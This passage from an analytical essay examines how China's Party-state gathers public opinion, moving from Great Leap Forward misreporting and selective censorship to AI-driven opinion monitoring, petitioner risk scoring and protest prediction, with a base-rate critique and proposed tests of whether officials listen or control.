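The Party's mass line was supposed to test ideas in practice, but the test failed during the Great Leap Forward, Mao's campaign to industrialise the countryside, because people were afraid to report the results. Local officials competed to report huge harvests. The government announced 375 million tonnes of grain for 1958, when the real figure was about 200 million, and went on taking grain from starving villages. When the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the campaign in 1959, Mao dismissed him. Tens of millions of people died in the famine.

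Censorship also helps to form the opinions that the monitors collect. In a 2013 study, King, Pan and Roberts found that Chinese censors left a good deal of criticism online but removed posts that might lead to collective action, whether or not these criticised the government. Officials could therefore still learn about a bad road or a corrupt mayor, but people had more trouble discovering how many others agreed with them and hearing arguments that might have changed their minds.

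### From measuring opinion to predicting trouble

AI lets officials monitor far more of what people write, and in more languages. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, describes a state-funded laboratory in Beijing that is developing language models for Mongolian, Tibetan, Uyghur and Korean. Commercial models handle these languages poorly because the market is small. The laboratory aims to build a "public-opinion prevention and control platform" that combines monitoring, analysis and early warning. AI now also does much of the censorship, but Ryan and colleagues conclude from 100 job advertisements that companies still need people for political judgment. These workers also correct the software's mistakes, which helps to train it.

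The newest proposals aim to predict what people will do. China Media Project's *Chinese Surveillance Gets the AI Treatment* (2026) describes a patent document that the Fujian Police Academy released in December 2025. The proposed system would use cameras, sound sensors and official reports to detect crowds that might become a "mass incident", the official term for protests, strikes and riots. It would use recordings of any incident it missed to improve later detection.

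A law university in Chongqing designed a system to assess petitioners, people who bring grievances to the government. It would look for strong emotion in their voices and faces when they meet officials. It would also rate them as high risk if, for example, they had posted inflammatory comments more than three times in a month, had lacked steady work for over a year, or had not left home for a week. It might have given the unemployed man in the county experiment that rating.

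A patent does not show that anyone uses the system. China Media Project's *Eliminating Unformed Threats* (2022) found close to 40 patent applications related to opinion monitoring from the previous decade, but it is hard to know how many led to working products. Leaked files from Geedge Networks, which makes censorship equipment, give better evidence of what one company was trying to do. According to Benson and Goldstein's *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas* (2026), Geedge researchers explored using language models to combine data on people's locations, browsing and social ties and anticipate what "harmful" individuals might do next. In 2024 they ran short of advanced chips and turned to simpler methods. Benson and Goldstein say the system's accuracy is unclear and may be weaker than its designers hope. Such projects can also fail outright, as in Russia, where a contractor never delivered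 the AI assistant that the security service had planned (Feoktistov and Koroleva, *Russian Security Service Planned AI Tool to Track Media*, 2026).

Even an accurate system would mostly flag harmless people. Suppose 100 people in a city of a million are organising a protest. A system that catches 90 of them and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else will list about 10,000 people, more than 99 percent of them wrongly.

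Scoring petitioners would also spoil the information that petitions provide. A woman who reports toxic gas is telling the government what she wants. If reporting it might put her on a police list, she has a reason to keep quiet, and if she does, officials could easily mistake the missing complaint for satisfaction.

### Telling listening from control

The same data can serve both purposes, and the report on Li Wenliang's death recommended both. To find out which matters more, researchers could track many complaints and record whether the government fixed the problem and whether it deleted the complaint. If it did both, it was looking after people while keeping them from learning that others were angry too. If it did neither, it may not have cared about the complaint.

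It would also help to vary need and threat separately, because every message in the county experiment described the same hardship. If officials responded more to a family with a sick child than to one without, even when neither made a threat, that would be evidence that they were listening. Researchers would also need to know what happened to the people who complained, and whether the police heard about them.

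The hardest test of the Party's claim to represent the people is whether they can stop something it wants. In November 2022, crowds in several cities protested against the strict lockdowns of the "zero-Covid" policy, which the government had long defended as putting the people first. The government dropped most of the restrictions on 7 December. The protests probably contributed, though the virus was already spreading out of control and the economy was suffering. But people had to protest in the streets to put pressure on the government, and police detained some of them for it.

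The drafting of the economic plan could provide a more peaceful test. The Party has published how many suggestions it accepted. If it also published the most popular ones it rejected, with its reasons, outsiders could see whether it had listened to people who disagreed with it, though those people would still need a way to press the Party to change its mind.
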